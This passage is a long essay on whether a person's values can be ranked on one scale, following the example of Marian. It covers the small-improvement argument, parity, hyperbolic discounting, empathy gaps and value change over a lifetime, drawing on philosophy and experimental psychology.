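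The budget formula requires something weaker than strong commensurability. Suppose Marian settled every conflict by whichever consideration seemed apt, and her verdicts happened to form a single ordering. An economist could then write a formula that reproduced them, although its score would measure nothing she considered when choosing. A refusal to trade one value for another does not always mean that a ranking is missing either. If her daughter's safety trumped music, in James Griffin's sense, the smallest gain in safety would be worth more to Marian than any amount of playing. She would have no rate of exchange between the two, but she would always know which to choose. The formula fails completely only if there are pairs of options she does not rank at all.

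### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and found neither career better. His example supports what philosophers now call the small-improvement argument. In Marian's case, let A be the orchestra post in another city, B her present life, and A+ the same post with £500 a year more. The argument runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
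2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

If two options are equally good, anything better than one is also better than the other. An extra £500 improves one of the lives, but Marian still does not prefer it to the other, so the two lives were not equal to begin with.

Decision theorists applied the same reasoning to preferences before Raz applied it to value. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. By this reasoning, Marian's preferences are incomplete, meaning that she neither ranks one life above the other nor is indifferent between them.

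Hardly anyone would deny that more pay improves the post. The claim that A+ is not better than B is also modest. Marian might well move for £50,000, but the argument needs only one improvement that would not persuade her to. Most of the dispute concerns the first premise, because one life may be better even though Marian can't say which.

### Ignorance, vagueness, parity or no ranking

Perhaps one life would suit her better and she doesn't know which. She has never lived in the other city, and she can't foresee how her daughter would take the move. If the true difference between the lives is worth tens of thousands of pounds to her, but she can't tell which is better, £500 won't help her work it out.

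This explains why she can't name the better life, but not why she remains undecided about what to do. If she thought either life equally likely to be the better one, and by similar margins, then £500 should be enough to make her choose the post, as it would be for a gambler choosing between two tickets with the same expected prize. A defender could answer that she has no exact odds in mind, but then her beliefs have a gap much like the supposed gap in her preferences. Ignorance is also a poor explanation when someone knows most of what matters about the options. Someone can finish a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, find neither nicer, and still find neither nicer when the tea is slightly more fragrant.

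John Broome attributes cases like Marian's to vagueness. He would compare her present life with versions of the orchestra post, from dreadful to marvellous. The dreadful ones are worse than staying and the marvellous ones are better. If exactly one version lies between these groups, it is equal to staying. If a range of versions does, it may be false that any of them is better or worse than staying, which would leave a gap in the ranking. Or it may be neither true nor false, as with the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome argues that the range can't include both kinds of case. Since "better than" is plainly vague, he concludes that the whole range is vague. His proof depends on a principle about comparisons to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples. A simpler argument for his view is that everyone already accepts that vagueness exists, so we should prefer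 it to a more mysterious explanation if it covers the same cases.

In *The possibility of parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) argued that two things can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she called being on a par. Her best-known illustration compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. Chang considers a series of sculptors that runs from Michelangelo down to a hack, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the hack, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference of a single kind can't make two comparable things incomparable. So Mozart is also comparable with every sculptor further up the series, including Michelangelo.

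Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objected that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing them all does. If "comparable with" is vague in the way that "heap" is, a series of small steps proves nothing. Chang had denied that it is vague, but she has also conceded that ruling out vagueness takes more than the small-improvement argument.

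In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) rejected both parity and gaps. They argued that, because of the logic of words such as "better" and "more", any two things that can be assessed in some respect must be comparable in that respect. One of their principles is that if one thing is good and another is not, the good one is better. If this is true and no ranking holds between Marian's life at home and a whole range of orchestra posts, then that life and all of those posts must fall on the same side of the line between good and not good. They must also fall on the same side of the lines for "fairly good" and "very good", which would be an odd coincidence. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, replied to the arguments that start from this principle. But even if Dorr and colleagues are right, their conclusion concerns which life is better,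 or which Marian likes more, and she may still not have ranked the lives all things considered.

| Explanation | How the two lives compare | Effect of knowing everything about both |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but Marian can't tell | She would learn the ranking |
| Vagueness | No fact settles which of the usual relations holds | The matter would stay unsettled until she drew a line |
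| Parity | They are on a par | They would still be on a par |
| Incompleteness | No ranking holds | There would still be none |

Ignorance would be the most convenient explanation for anyone extrapolating Marian's preferences, since information alone would then complete her ranking. If any of the other three is right, an informed Marian might still settle on one life, but she would be creating a ranking rather than discovering one, and she could create a different one if she began again. The small-improvement argument doesn't establish which of the four explanations is right, but it makes it hard to believe that Marian's hesitation is only a tie.

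### Choosing before the conflict is settled

People have to choose even when they have no ranking. Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for doing so. Under the stricter one, an option is justified only if it is at least as good as every alternative. Under the looser one, which he called maximisation, it is enough that no alternative is better. If Marian can't rank the post against staying, the stricter standard permits neither and the looser one permits both. (A run of such permitted choices might leave her worse off than when she began.)

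Isaac Levi, in his 1986 book *Hard Choices*, proposed a standard between the two. He thought a rational person might still be conflicted when she has to decide, and should then admit this rather than pretend to have weighed everything up. He represented her state of mind by the set of rankings she is not yet ready to rule out. If the set includes a ranking by music and a ranking by family life, it also includes every weighted compromise between them. An option is admissible if it comes first on at least one ranking in the set.

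Suppose Marian scores three jobs from 0 to 10 on each value:

| Job | Music | Family life |
|---|---|---|
| Touring orchestra | 10 | 2 |
| Teaching at the local school | 2 | 10 |
| Playing in a distant theatre | 3 | 3 |

Sen's looser standard permits the theatre if "better" means better on every ranking in the set, because neither of the other jobs beats it on both values. Levi's standard excludes it. With equal weights, the orchestra and the school both score 6 and the theatre scores 3. With any other weights, either the orchestra or the school scores more than 6. Marian may not know how much music matters compared with her family, but the theatre is the wrong choice whatever the answer.

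The orchestra and the school are both admissible. On Levi's account, she may choose between them on secondary grounds, for example by taking the job whose worst outcome is less bad. If she takes the school for that reason, she hasn't concluded that her family matters more than music. The conflict remains, and she may resolve it later.

Levi's approach also handles a puzzle about risk that Caspar Hare raised. Suppose a coin toss will decide between the orchestra post and Marian's present life. Under the first plan, she gets the post on heads and her present life on tails, with £500 added either way. Under the second, the outcomes are swapped and nothing is added. The first plan looks obviously better. But if the coin lands heads, she will have the post with £500 where she could have had her present life, and she can't say that this is an improvement. The same is true of tails. On each ranking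 in Levi's set, however, the first plan has the higher average value, because both plans give the same lives with the same chances and only the first adds money. Marian can therefore prefer it without ranking the two lives, so a gap in her preferences need not affect every choice that involves them.

### A common value signal in the brain

Some neuroscientists think the brain puts different goods on one scale to choose between them. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in monkeys that were choosing between different amounts of two juices. They worked out how many drops of one juice each monkey would accept in place of a drop of the other. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice on that scale, whichever juice it was. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues used brain imaging to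 study people, and found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a nearby region, also rose with the value people placed on money, snacks and trinkets alike.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such a scale. Suppose someone learns to choose between goods worth $1,000,000 and $100,000, and separately between goods worth $1,000 and $100. If their brain recorded only which item was better in each pair, it would mark the $100,000 item as worse and the $1,000 item as better, and they might then choose the $1,000 item over the $100,000 one. People don't make this mistake, so their brains must keep some record of value that carries over from one comparison to the next.

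Later work found that neurons that respond to value adjust their firing to the range of rewards available, so the same firing rate may stand for a large reward on one day and a small one on another. In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the evidence doesn't show that the brain computes economic value at all. An animal could learn directly what to do in each situation, and signals that look like value might reflect attention or the likelihood of acting. Many neuroscientists still accept that activity in these regions tracks how much people want quite different things, but they disagree about what the signal is for.

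Even on the most favourable reading, we can learn little about Marian's two lives from the findings, because the experiments used goods that people and monkeys trade easily. A signal that rises with whatever she is about to choose could also occur if her rates of exchange changed from day to day.

### Three systems that drive choice

Another line of research seemed to point the other way, towards conflict built into the brain. In a 2011 chapter, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described three systems that jointly drive choice:

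- The model-based system predicts what each action would lead to and evaluates the results. It is the basis of planning.
- The model-free or habitual system stores how well actions have worked in the past, without any record of what they produced. A rat that has learned to press a lever for cheese will go on pressing from habit after the cheese has been poisoned.
- The Pavlovian system produces built-in reactions, such as approaching food. Wayne Hershberger showed in 1986 that chicks kept running towards a food cup even though he had arranged for it to recede whenever they approached, so that they could reach it only by walking away.

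Popular accounts in 2011 and 2012 presented this as part of the leading theory of human choice and hopefully suggested that people might, on reflection, disown the habitual and Pavlovian systems as crude short cuts. If the model-based system had coherent preferences, those would be the person's real values, and much of the apparent conflict would disappear. Sceptics replied that love and friendship might depend on the two rejected systems. They added that natural selection had shaped only the behaviour that the systems produced together, so there was little reason to trust one of them alone.

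Dayan pointed out that the systems can produce different actions even if they share one set of values for outcomes, although both sides tended to assume that the systems' values differ. The rat does not want poisoned cheese but acts from a habit based on old information, so its behaviour is not evidence that its values lack a common scale.

The theory has lasted in a looser form. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues reported in 2011 that people in a two-stage gambling task mixed planning with habit-like learning, and that signals in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both. But Anne Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued in 2020 that dividing learning into model-based (planning) and model-free (habit-like) lumps together many processes that overlap and depend on one another. Researchers still use the distinction to describe kinds of computation, but it gives little support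 to the idea that the brain has three separate valuation systems, and even less to the idea that one of them holds a person's true preferences.

### Whether settling a conflict requires weighing

People who debate these questions online disagree about whether a mind could resolve conflicts among its values without a common scale. One side argues that it could not, because weighing two values against each other means measuring both on one dimension, as a balance compares a book and a brick by mass. On this view, either one value can be converted into the other, or both are means to some third thing. One defender said that he ultimately cared only about suffering, and used it to settle every conflict.

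The other side offers a simple hypothetical creature as a counterexample. It ordinarily wants to play, but it wants food when its blood sugar falls and wants to run when it is in danger. When it is both hungry and in danger, it freezes. These rules always give it something to do, but nothing in it measures how much play would make up for a missed meal. Each rule has an evolutionary reason, but the creature itself need not be pursuing survival or any other common goal. Governments work somewhat like this. Voting systems and parliamentary procedure often settle clashes between liberty and security without anyone converting one into the other.

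The design does show that a mind can settle conflicts without weighing. Defenders of a common scale could always write down a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the creature does in each state and 0 to everything else, but it would only restate the rules, without measuring the value of play against that of food. The argument from weighing also doesn't establish that all values share one scale. Under Richardson's weak commensurability, each conflict can have its own ranking without a single value behind them all. Chang makes the related point that we can compare careers for "goodness of career" even if the phrase only stands for a list of the things that matter in a career.

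Unlike the creature, Marian can ask whether she approves of her own rules. If hunger always made her leave a rehearsal, she might think that a bad rule. She would need some basis for this judgement, but it could be a verdict on that one case. So reflection doesn't require a common scale either, but without one she may reach many separate verdicts and still have no general way to weigh her values in cases she hasn't yet considered.

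### Attempts to write down a utility function

If a person's values share a scale, one might expect the person to be able to give them rough numbers. *Post Your Utility Function*, an essay on an online forum, describes an attempt. The writer listed things they wanted and gave each a number of points. To check the numbers, the writer usually imagined having one item and being offered another in exchange, then reversed the offer. The writer often refused both trades, and offering several of one item for one of the other seldom helped. Similar items were fairly easy to compare, but items from different areas of life usually weren't. Two months later, the writer concluded that the numbers had been completely wrong.

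Few readers who tried did better. Some assigned prices or points to a few pastimes, and one admitted that the results were more flattering than accurate. Another reader objected that being unable to write down a utility function doesn't show that a person lacks one, since nobody can write down their own quantum wave function either. Values also interact, so any list of separate scores is misleading. One reader remarked, for example, that a person with a computer and an internet connection might want little else.

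A more specific explanation for the pairs of refusals is that people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Suppose X is worth 10 to someone and Y is worth 12. Giving up X for Y would feel like losing 20 to gain 12, so she refuses. Giving up Y for X would feel like losing 24 to gain 10, so she refuses that too. If Y improves until it is worth 14, she still won't give up X for it. She behaves as the small-improvement argument describes, although her values share a scale and she would choose Y if she owned neither. Anyone testing for incompleteness should therefore ask about things the person doesn't yet have. But three of the original Ys would be worth 36 to her if each added as much as the last, so she should accept them for one X. The essayist usually refused even offers of that sort, so dislike of loss probably explains only some of the refusals.

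A reluctance to trade may explain other cases. In experiments described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas found that people chose most easily between money and something like friendship, which loses some of its value when traded. They inferred that people were following a rule rather than calculating a trade-off. Raz gave a reason for such a rule when he argued that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of being a companion. Most people would be indignant at an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month. If he is right, a procedure that found Marian's price for a month away from her daughter would change something she values while measuring it.

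*240 questions for your utility function* takes the opposite view and claims that 120 ratios, one for each pair of sixteen basic values, are enough to describe what a person wants. If the ratios were coherent, 15 would be enough, because the rest could be calculated from them. Someone who cares twice as much about friendship as about adventure, and three times as much about adventure as about beauty, must care six times as much about friendship as about beauty. The other 105 would be a good test of whether the person has a scale. But fixed ratios can't describe even an orderly person like Marian, whose rate of exchange between music and family depends on how much of each she already has.

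### Why evolution might leave values unranked

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that we should expect people to have many values with no fixed weights. He builds on Donald Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, a mechanism inside an organism that rejects a harmful action before the action can kill it. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out poisonous berries before they can poison it. Evolution added such mechanisms piecemeal, from taste, pain and fear to abstract ideas and social norms, and they deal with different problems over different lengths of time. Heylighen maintains that the brain never adds their outputs into a single score, and that it resolves conflicts between them through something like a discussion among them.

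He also doubts that anyone could supply the missing weights. A shopper might judge a product by its safety, price, beauty, durability and twenty other things. She would have to decide whether safety mattered three times as much as beauty or one and a half times, and whether such scores could be added at all. A complete formula would therefore be very hard to write, but the shopper's preferences need not have gaps, since she may rank any two products without being able to explain how.

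The evolutionary argument has a weakness too. Natural selection shaped all these mechanisms by one standard, reproductive success, and could have tuned how they trade off against each other. Heylighen says that selection removes organisms that systematically make the same mistake. But it could do this only for choices that their ancestors faced repeatedly, such as whether to keep feeding when a predator was near. Marian's ancestors never faced her choice between an orchestra and a food bank. On this account, people should trade off food against danger fairly consistently but have much patchier rankings of careers, causes and ways of life.

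## How mood, need and delay decide which value is acted on

On Monday Marian plans to practise the viola on Friday evening, but when Friday comes she lies on the sofa instead. She may care less about music when she is tired. Or she may care as much as ever but choose the sofa because it is close and the next rehearsal is a long way off, or because she can think only about her aching feet. Anyone extrapolating her preferences needs to know which explanation is right, because a change in her values would alter v, the set of values that her reflection starts from, but a lapse of attention would not.

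### Hot and cold states

In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) argued that people often knowingly act against their own interests because of visceral factors, such as hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving, moods and emotions. These factors feel good or bad in themselves and also change how much a person wants other things.

A person in such a state is "hot", and otherwise "cold". Loewenstein and his colleagues argued that people in one state find it very hard to imagine being in the other, much as they find it hard to imagine a stranger's feelings. They called this an intrapersonal empathy gap. For example, someone who has just eaten a huge dinner says she will skip breakfast, then eats her usual breakfast the next morning. In one of their experiments, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a general-knowledge quiz. Those who chose before attempting the quiz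 took the chocolate much more often than those who had tried it and become curious.

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested the gap with hunger, a state that people know well. They offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack to receive in a week's time. Each person chose from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. Some people chose straight after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Within each group, half would get the snack after lunch and half in the late afternoon. When the researchers came back, they claimed to have no record of the earlier choices and let everyone choose again.

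| When choosing ahead | When eating | Chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead | Chose an unhealthy snack on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 44% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

(The figures for the day itself follow from the numbers of people who switched, and may be a point or two out.)

Two of the groups were due to eat their snack just after lunch. In the group that chose while hungry, 44 per cent asked for an unhealthy snack, compared with 26 per cent of the group that chose while sated. The snacks and the expected appetite were the same for both, so the difference came from how hungry people were when they chose. People also took their future appetite into account. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78 per cent picked an unhealthy snack for an afternoon when they expected to be hungry, compared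 with 44 per cent for just after lunch.

Hunger gives a person who values both pleasure and health a good reason to choose chocolate, since chocolate tastes better to a hungry person and does more for her. Her values can stay the same while her choice changes. She has no such reason to let today's hunger decide what she will eat after lunch next week. In that case the hunger has drawn her attention to pleasure without making pleasure any more important on the day. (Read and van Leeuwen used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, so tiredness may explain part of the effect, but the same reasoning would apply.)

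The share choosing junk food rose even in the two groups whose appetite was the same on both occasions, from 78 to 92 per cent in the group that was hungry both times and from 26 to 70 per cent in the group that was sated both times. An empathy gap can't explain this, because these people could predict what they would want by noticing what they wanted now. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such smokers know exactly how strong the craving is, since they are feeling it, but they demand more self-control of their future selves than of their present ones.

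Altogether, about 70 of the 99 people who had first chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Read and van Leeuwen suspected that a healthy plan still did some good. Among people who were hungry on the day, those who had planned when full ate slightly more fruit than those who had planned when hungry. But the difference was about two people in fifty, which is weak evidence that planning when full helps.

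### Craving and mood

Jarrett (2007) reports in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* that Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues found a similar gap among people dependent on opioids. For eight weeks, they studied 13 people who had given up heroin and were taking a substitute, buprenorphine. The patients made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median value they placed on the extra dose was $35 straight after a dose and $60 just before one, when they were craving it.

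The patients were pricing the same dose for the same day, so at least one of the two prices must be a poor estimate of what the dose would be worth to them then. The researchers concluded that sated patients underestimated their future craving. In another part of the study, patients who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at $75, which suggests that $60 was the better forecast. But the better forecast of what a patient will pay is not necessarily the better guide to what he values. A man trying to give up opioids may regard the $35 as his own considered price and the $75 as a product of his addiction. The exact sums are also uncertain because the study had only 13 patients.

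Craving seems to multiply the value that a person already places on a kind of food, as well as drawing attention to it. In experiments, people who craved a snack offered more money for it and for similar snacks, and the increase was greater for larger portions. If craving added a fixed urge to have some of the food, the increase would be the same for any portion. Someone who would normally pay £1 for one chocolate bar and £1.80 for two might pay £1.50 and £2.70 when craving chocolate. She wants the chocolate more, at least until the craving passes, but she may still value her health.

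Moods may affect people in a similar way. *Fluctuations in craving and mood state bias subjective valuation in addiction*, a conference abstract, describes patients who priced various goods over two days while reporting how they felt. They would pay more for goods connected with their own opioid use when they felt more craving, stress or boredom, or were less happy. These effects were largely separate, so stress or boredom was not simply a sign of craving. But the patients' moods varied naturally, so something else may have changed both a patient's mood and the price.

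### Raising one value lowers its opposites

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten kinds of value in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. They form four broader groups. Self-transcendence values, such as helpfulness and equality, lie opposite self-enhancement values, such as wealth and ambition. Openness values, such as creativity and curiosity, lie opposite conservation values, such as obedience and social order. Studies in more than 70 countries have broadly supported this pattern. People who rate one value highly also tend to rate its neighbours highly, and often rate its opposites lower.

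These correlations don't show that changing one value would change the others. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues tested whether it would in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009). Their first experiment used value self-confrontation, in which people receive feedback suggesting that they fall short on some value by their own standards of competence or morality. People usually respond by rating that value as more important. Among the values that the feedback had not mentioned, compatible ones rose in importance, opposed ones fell, and those at right angles on the circle stayed the same.

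If the food bank's organiser persuaded Marian that she was neglecting helpfulness, the model predicts that she would also care less about wealth and ambition, even though nobody had mentioned either. Her love of creative work would not change, because the model places creativity at right angles to helpfulness. She might still enjoy playing the viola but lose interest in being the best player in the quartet.

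In the other four experiments, Maio and colleagues used priming, which means briefly bringing an idea to mind. People primed with security values cleaned more and showed less curiosity, while those primed with self-direction did the opposite. Priming achievement made people do better at puzzles and help the experimenter less, and priming benevolence had the opposite effects. Priming security also reduced people's tendency to rate themselves above average, and priming stimulation increased it.

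A few words about success probably drew these people's attention away from kindness rather than making them value it less, since attention is scarce too. Self-confrontation looks more like a real change in values, because people revised their ratings after judging that they fell short of their own standards. But they might also have rated a value highly only because it was still on their minds. The priming results are weaker evidence, also because other psychologists have since failed to reproduce some of the best-known priming effects of that period.

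### Why nearer rewards win

Suppose Marian's quartet rehearses every five days. Thirty-six hours before each rehearsal she has a free evening, when she can either relax or practise. Relaxing is worth 50 to her at once. Practising is worth 100, but only when the rehearsal goes well a day and a half later. Many experiments suggest that people and animals value a delayed reward roughly according to the formula

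V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the value of the reward when it arrives, D is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, so psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1 per day, Marian values the two options as follows:

| Time before the free evening | Relaxing | Practising |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 25 | 28.6 |
| Half a day | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| None | 50 | 40 |

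The day before her free evening, she prefers to practise. By the next morning she is indifferent, and by the evening she prefers to relax. Her values never change in this model, because relaxing is worth 50 when it comes and practising is worth 100 throughout. She can picture the rehearsal clearly and still give it too little weight, because half a day's delay matters far more when a reward is close than when it is distant.

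A bank discounts differently, taking off the same proportion for each day of delay, which gives an exponential curve. If Marian discounted by 40 per cent a day, practising would be worth 46.5 to her on the evening and relaxing 50. A day earlier, both values would be 40 per cent lower, at 27.9 and 30, so she would still prefer relaxing. An exponential discounter can be very impatient, but delay alone never reverses her preference.

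A hyperbolic discounter's preferences aren't coherent over time, since her ranking depends on when she makes it. A dealer could buy her winter coat cheaply in spring and sell it back to her for more in autumn, year after year. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that together guarantee her a loss.

### Ainslie's account of willpower

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed the hyperbolic curve in the mid-1970s, after experiments with pigeons. When given the chance in advance, the birds sometimes chose to prevent a smaller, earlier reward from becoming available. A person does the same when she locks her savings away or asks a friend to come round and make her practise. But Ainslie was mainly interested in how people resist temptation without outside help, and the curve suggested an answer.

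Suppose Marian decides about her next four free evenings together. If she relaxes on all of them, the rewards come after 0, 5, 10 and 15 days and are worth 50 + 8.3 + 4.5 + 3.1 = 66.0 to her now. If she practises on all of them, the rewards come after 1.5, 6.5, 11.5 and 16.5 days and are worth 40 + 13.3 + 8.0 + 5.7 = 67.0. She therefore prefers to practise, although relaxing would be worth 10 more on the first evening alone. The extra day and a half of delay makes little difference on the later evenings, so practising is worth more on each of them, and together these advantages exceed 10. With only three evenings she would still relax, by 62.9 to 61.3. Ainslie calls deciding about the evenings together bundling. It would not help an exponential discounter, who would multiply the values of both options by the same factor for each later evening.

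Experiments support the prediction. Kirby and Guastello had students choose, for each of five weeks, between a smaller sum immediately and a larger one a week later. Students who had to choose for all five weeks at once took the larger sums more often than students who chose week by week, and the effect was greater when the reward was pizza. Ainslie and Monterosso found that rats also chose larger, later rewards more often when one choice determined the outcome of three trials.

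Outside the laboratory, Marian doesn't have to choose for four evenings at once, so she can break her resolution on any evening. Ainslie argues that she can keep it by treating tonight's choice as a test case. If she practises tonight, she can expect to practise next time. If she gives in, she loses confidence that she will ever keep to the plan, so she stops counting the later rewards and again compares only 50 with 40. Ainslie likens this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if they all cooperate. The players are Marian on successive evenings, and Ainslie uses "the will" to mean the bargain they keep.

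At a conference in 2003 he illustrated the idea with an imaginary game show. He would go along the rows and ask each member of the audience to say "cooperate" or "defect". Anyone who defected would get a euro, while anyone who cooperated would win ten cents for everybody in the room, herself included. The game would stop at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. Cooperating costs a player 90 cents, so she gains only if her choice leads more than nine later players to switch from defecting to cooperating. She has only one turn, so nobody can punish her for defecting, but the people after her will take her choice as a sign of how the game is going.

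Ainslie and Monterosso gave another argument for the theory. In their thought experiment, an angel tells a woman who is trying to quit smoking that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. She would then have no reason to refuse a cigarette now. If the angel told her instead that she would never smoke again after today, one more cigarette would do no harm. Refusing is worth the effort only while her future is uncertain, so tonight's cigarette must matter to her as a precedent.

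On Ainslie's account, tonight's choice is evidence about what the smoker will do later, but it also affects what she does. If she sees herself give in, she expects to fail again, so she has less to lose by smoking tomorrow. A sceptic might object that it makes no sense to refuse a cigarette just to get good news about oneself, but that objection treats the choice only as evidence. The argument from the angel is less secure, since some people dislike being ruled by a craving and would refuse a cigarette for that reason alone, even if it set no precedent.

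Ainslie also describes the drawbacks of this kind of self-control. People look for exceptions that won't count as precedents, such as a dieter's Thanksgiving dinner. They may also become so afraid of setting a bad precedent that they can't relax a rule when they should. He traces miserliness to this fear, and in extreme cases obsessive-compulsive personality disorder. So this self-control leads people to act on their more far-sighted preference, which they would not always endorse. A miser looking back over his life might wish he had spent more.

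### Doubts about the hyperbola

Several theories predict the same changes of mind without a hyperbolic curve. Economists often use a simpler formula, which Read and van Leeuwen applied to their snack study. It multiplies every delayed reward by a constant β below 1, in addition to any ordinary exponential discounting, and leaves immediate rewards unchanged. If β is 0.45 and Marian doesn't otherwise discount, practising is worth 45 on the evening itself and relaxing 50, so she relaxes, as she does under the hyperbolic formula. The day before, practising is worth 45 and relaxing 22.5, so she prefers to practise. Bundling also works under this formula, because over two evenings practising is worth 90 and relaxing 72.5. We therefore can't use the bundling experiments to determine which formula is right. Ainslie maintains that the hyperbola fits better in experiments that measure the exact shape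 of the curve.

Even if the shape is right, a person's k varies with their state and with the reward. In 2002, Giordano, Bickel and colleagues studied people dependent on opioids and found that a hyperbola described their choices well. They discounted delayed rewards more steeply when deprived of the drug than when they had just had it, more steeply for heroin than for money, and less steeply for larger rewards. Delay and bodily need therefore interact. If Marian is tired, she may be drawn to the sofa both because she wants rest more and because she gives less weight to the future.

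Some psychologists explain sudden changes of mind by cues rather than delay. A diner who meant to skip dessert changes her mind when the trolley arrives, because seeing the cakes makes her hungry. Ainslie replies that people should learn to expect such effects. He points out that addicts often foresee their lapses and take precautions, and argues that if a cue reliably made a reward better, people would value that reward more from the start. The snack experiment makes this reply less convincing, since the office workers misjudged their appetites despite long experience of being hungry in the afternoon. Cues and delay may well both play a part.

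People may also discount different kinds of reward at different rates. If Marian discounted rest quickly and music slowly, but both exponentially, she could still change her mind as the evening approached. Ainslie points out that the smaller and larger rewards in the main experiments were of the same kind, so different rates can't explain those results. They could easily explain Marian's change of mind, because the values she chooses between in ordinary life are seldom of the same kind.

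On a more charitable theory, the curve is a sensible response to risk. Suppose promised rewards fall through at some constant rate λ, so that a reward at delay D survives with probability e^(−λD). If Marian doesn't know λ, and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average probability that the reward survives is 1/(1 + kD). She would then discount hyperbolically without making any mistake. But after a day in which neither reward had fallen through, she would think the risk was lower, and her k would drop from 1 to 0.5. When the evening came, practising would be worth 57.1 to her and relaxing 50, and she would keep to her plan, so risk can explain the shape of the curve but not why she gives in.

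### Values over adult life

Changes over years are harder to dismiss as lapses. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, review evidence that older people give more importance to conservation values and less to openness than younger people do. Comparisons between age groups can't fully separate the effects of ageing from those of growing up in a different generation. But studies that followed the same people also found changes. In one, students cared less about extrinsic aims, such as money and image, by the end of college. When a person's values change, values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle tend to move in opposite directions.

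People seem to underestimate how much their values will change, which Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson called the end of history illusion. They asked some people how much ten basic values had changed for them over the past ten years, and others how much they expected the same values to change over the next ten. The first group reported more change than the second predicted. Forty-year-olds looking back and thirty-year-olds looking ahead are both describing the decade from thirty to forty, so unless the generations differ, at least one group must be wrong.

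Faulty memory may explain part of the mistake. People infer what they used to think from what they think now and from theories about how people change. For example, Read and van Leeuwen mention research in which people who believed that everyone grows more conservative with age remembered being more liberal than they had been. Such a theory would exaggerate past change, but people also tend to assume that they have always held their present opinions, which would hide it. To find out how well people foresee their values, researchers would have to record their predictions and then question the same people ten years later.

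Foad and colleagues examined how people expect their values to change. In the first of their four studies, 124 undergraduates, nearly all women, rated the importance of ten values in their past, present and future. Half the students rated self-transcendence and self-enhancement values, and half rated openness and conservation values. On average, they saw both self-transcendence and self-enhancement becoming more important from past to present to future. They expected to become both more generous and more ambitious, although values on opposite sides of the circle usually trade off against each other. They also expected to value openness more, whereas older people on average value it less.

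The students didn't have to say how far ahead they were looking, so some may have meant next year rather than old age. Their forecasts may also have described the people they hoped to become. In the last study, older participants showed some signs of recognising that opposed values conflict with each other. People's expected values also predicted what they intended to do later, even after Foad and colleagues controlled for their present values. So a forecast of one's own values can shape one's plans even if it is inaccurate.

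### Whether values really change

All this assumes that people come to hold different values, rather than finding new ways to pursue the ones they always had. The researcher Nora Ammann defends this assumption and describes three ways values change. A meat-eater who comes to believe that animals matter morally and gives up meat has replaced one value with another. A brave man who also comes to value compassion has added a value. A woman who thought honesty meant not saying anything false, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements, has refined a value.

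On Ammann's account, a change in values is real only if it could have gone differently. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may decide that only a strong state can keep people safe. If the child's experiences help determine which, the adult's values were not already present in the child. This test seems too strict. Suppose everyone inevitably came to care more about tradition by the age of seventy. A woman of twenty would still care less about it now, so her present values would differ from her values at seventy even though she could not have avoided the change.

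Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and keep meeting things they have never thought about, so they have to form new opinions. She counts this as a change in values. But a new opinion may come from an old value. When Marian first hears of a charity that supplies wheelchairs, she may approve immediately because she already cares about helping people. The argument is much stronger when her existing values allow more than one answer, because then whatever she decides adds something to them. This is the case with the software that would make recordings of her playing after her death.

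Two philosophers describe changes in values that are harder to explain as new applications of old ones. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which alter what people care about in ways they can't fully imagine beforehand. Agnes Callard writes about aspiration, which is trying to acquire a value one can't yet fully appreciate. When Marian took up the viola as a girl, she had only a sense that there was something in music worth coming to love. She could hardly have done it for the pleasures of playing quartets, since she had no real idea what they were.

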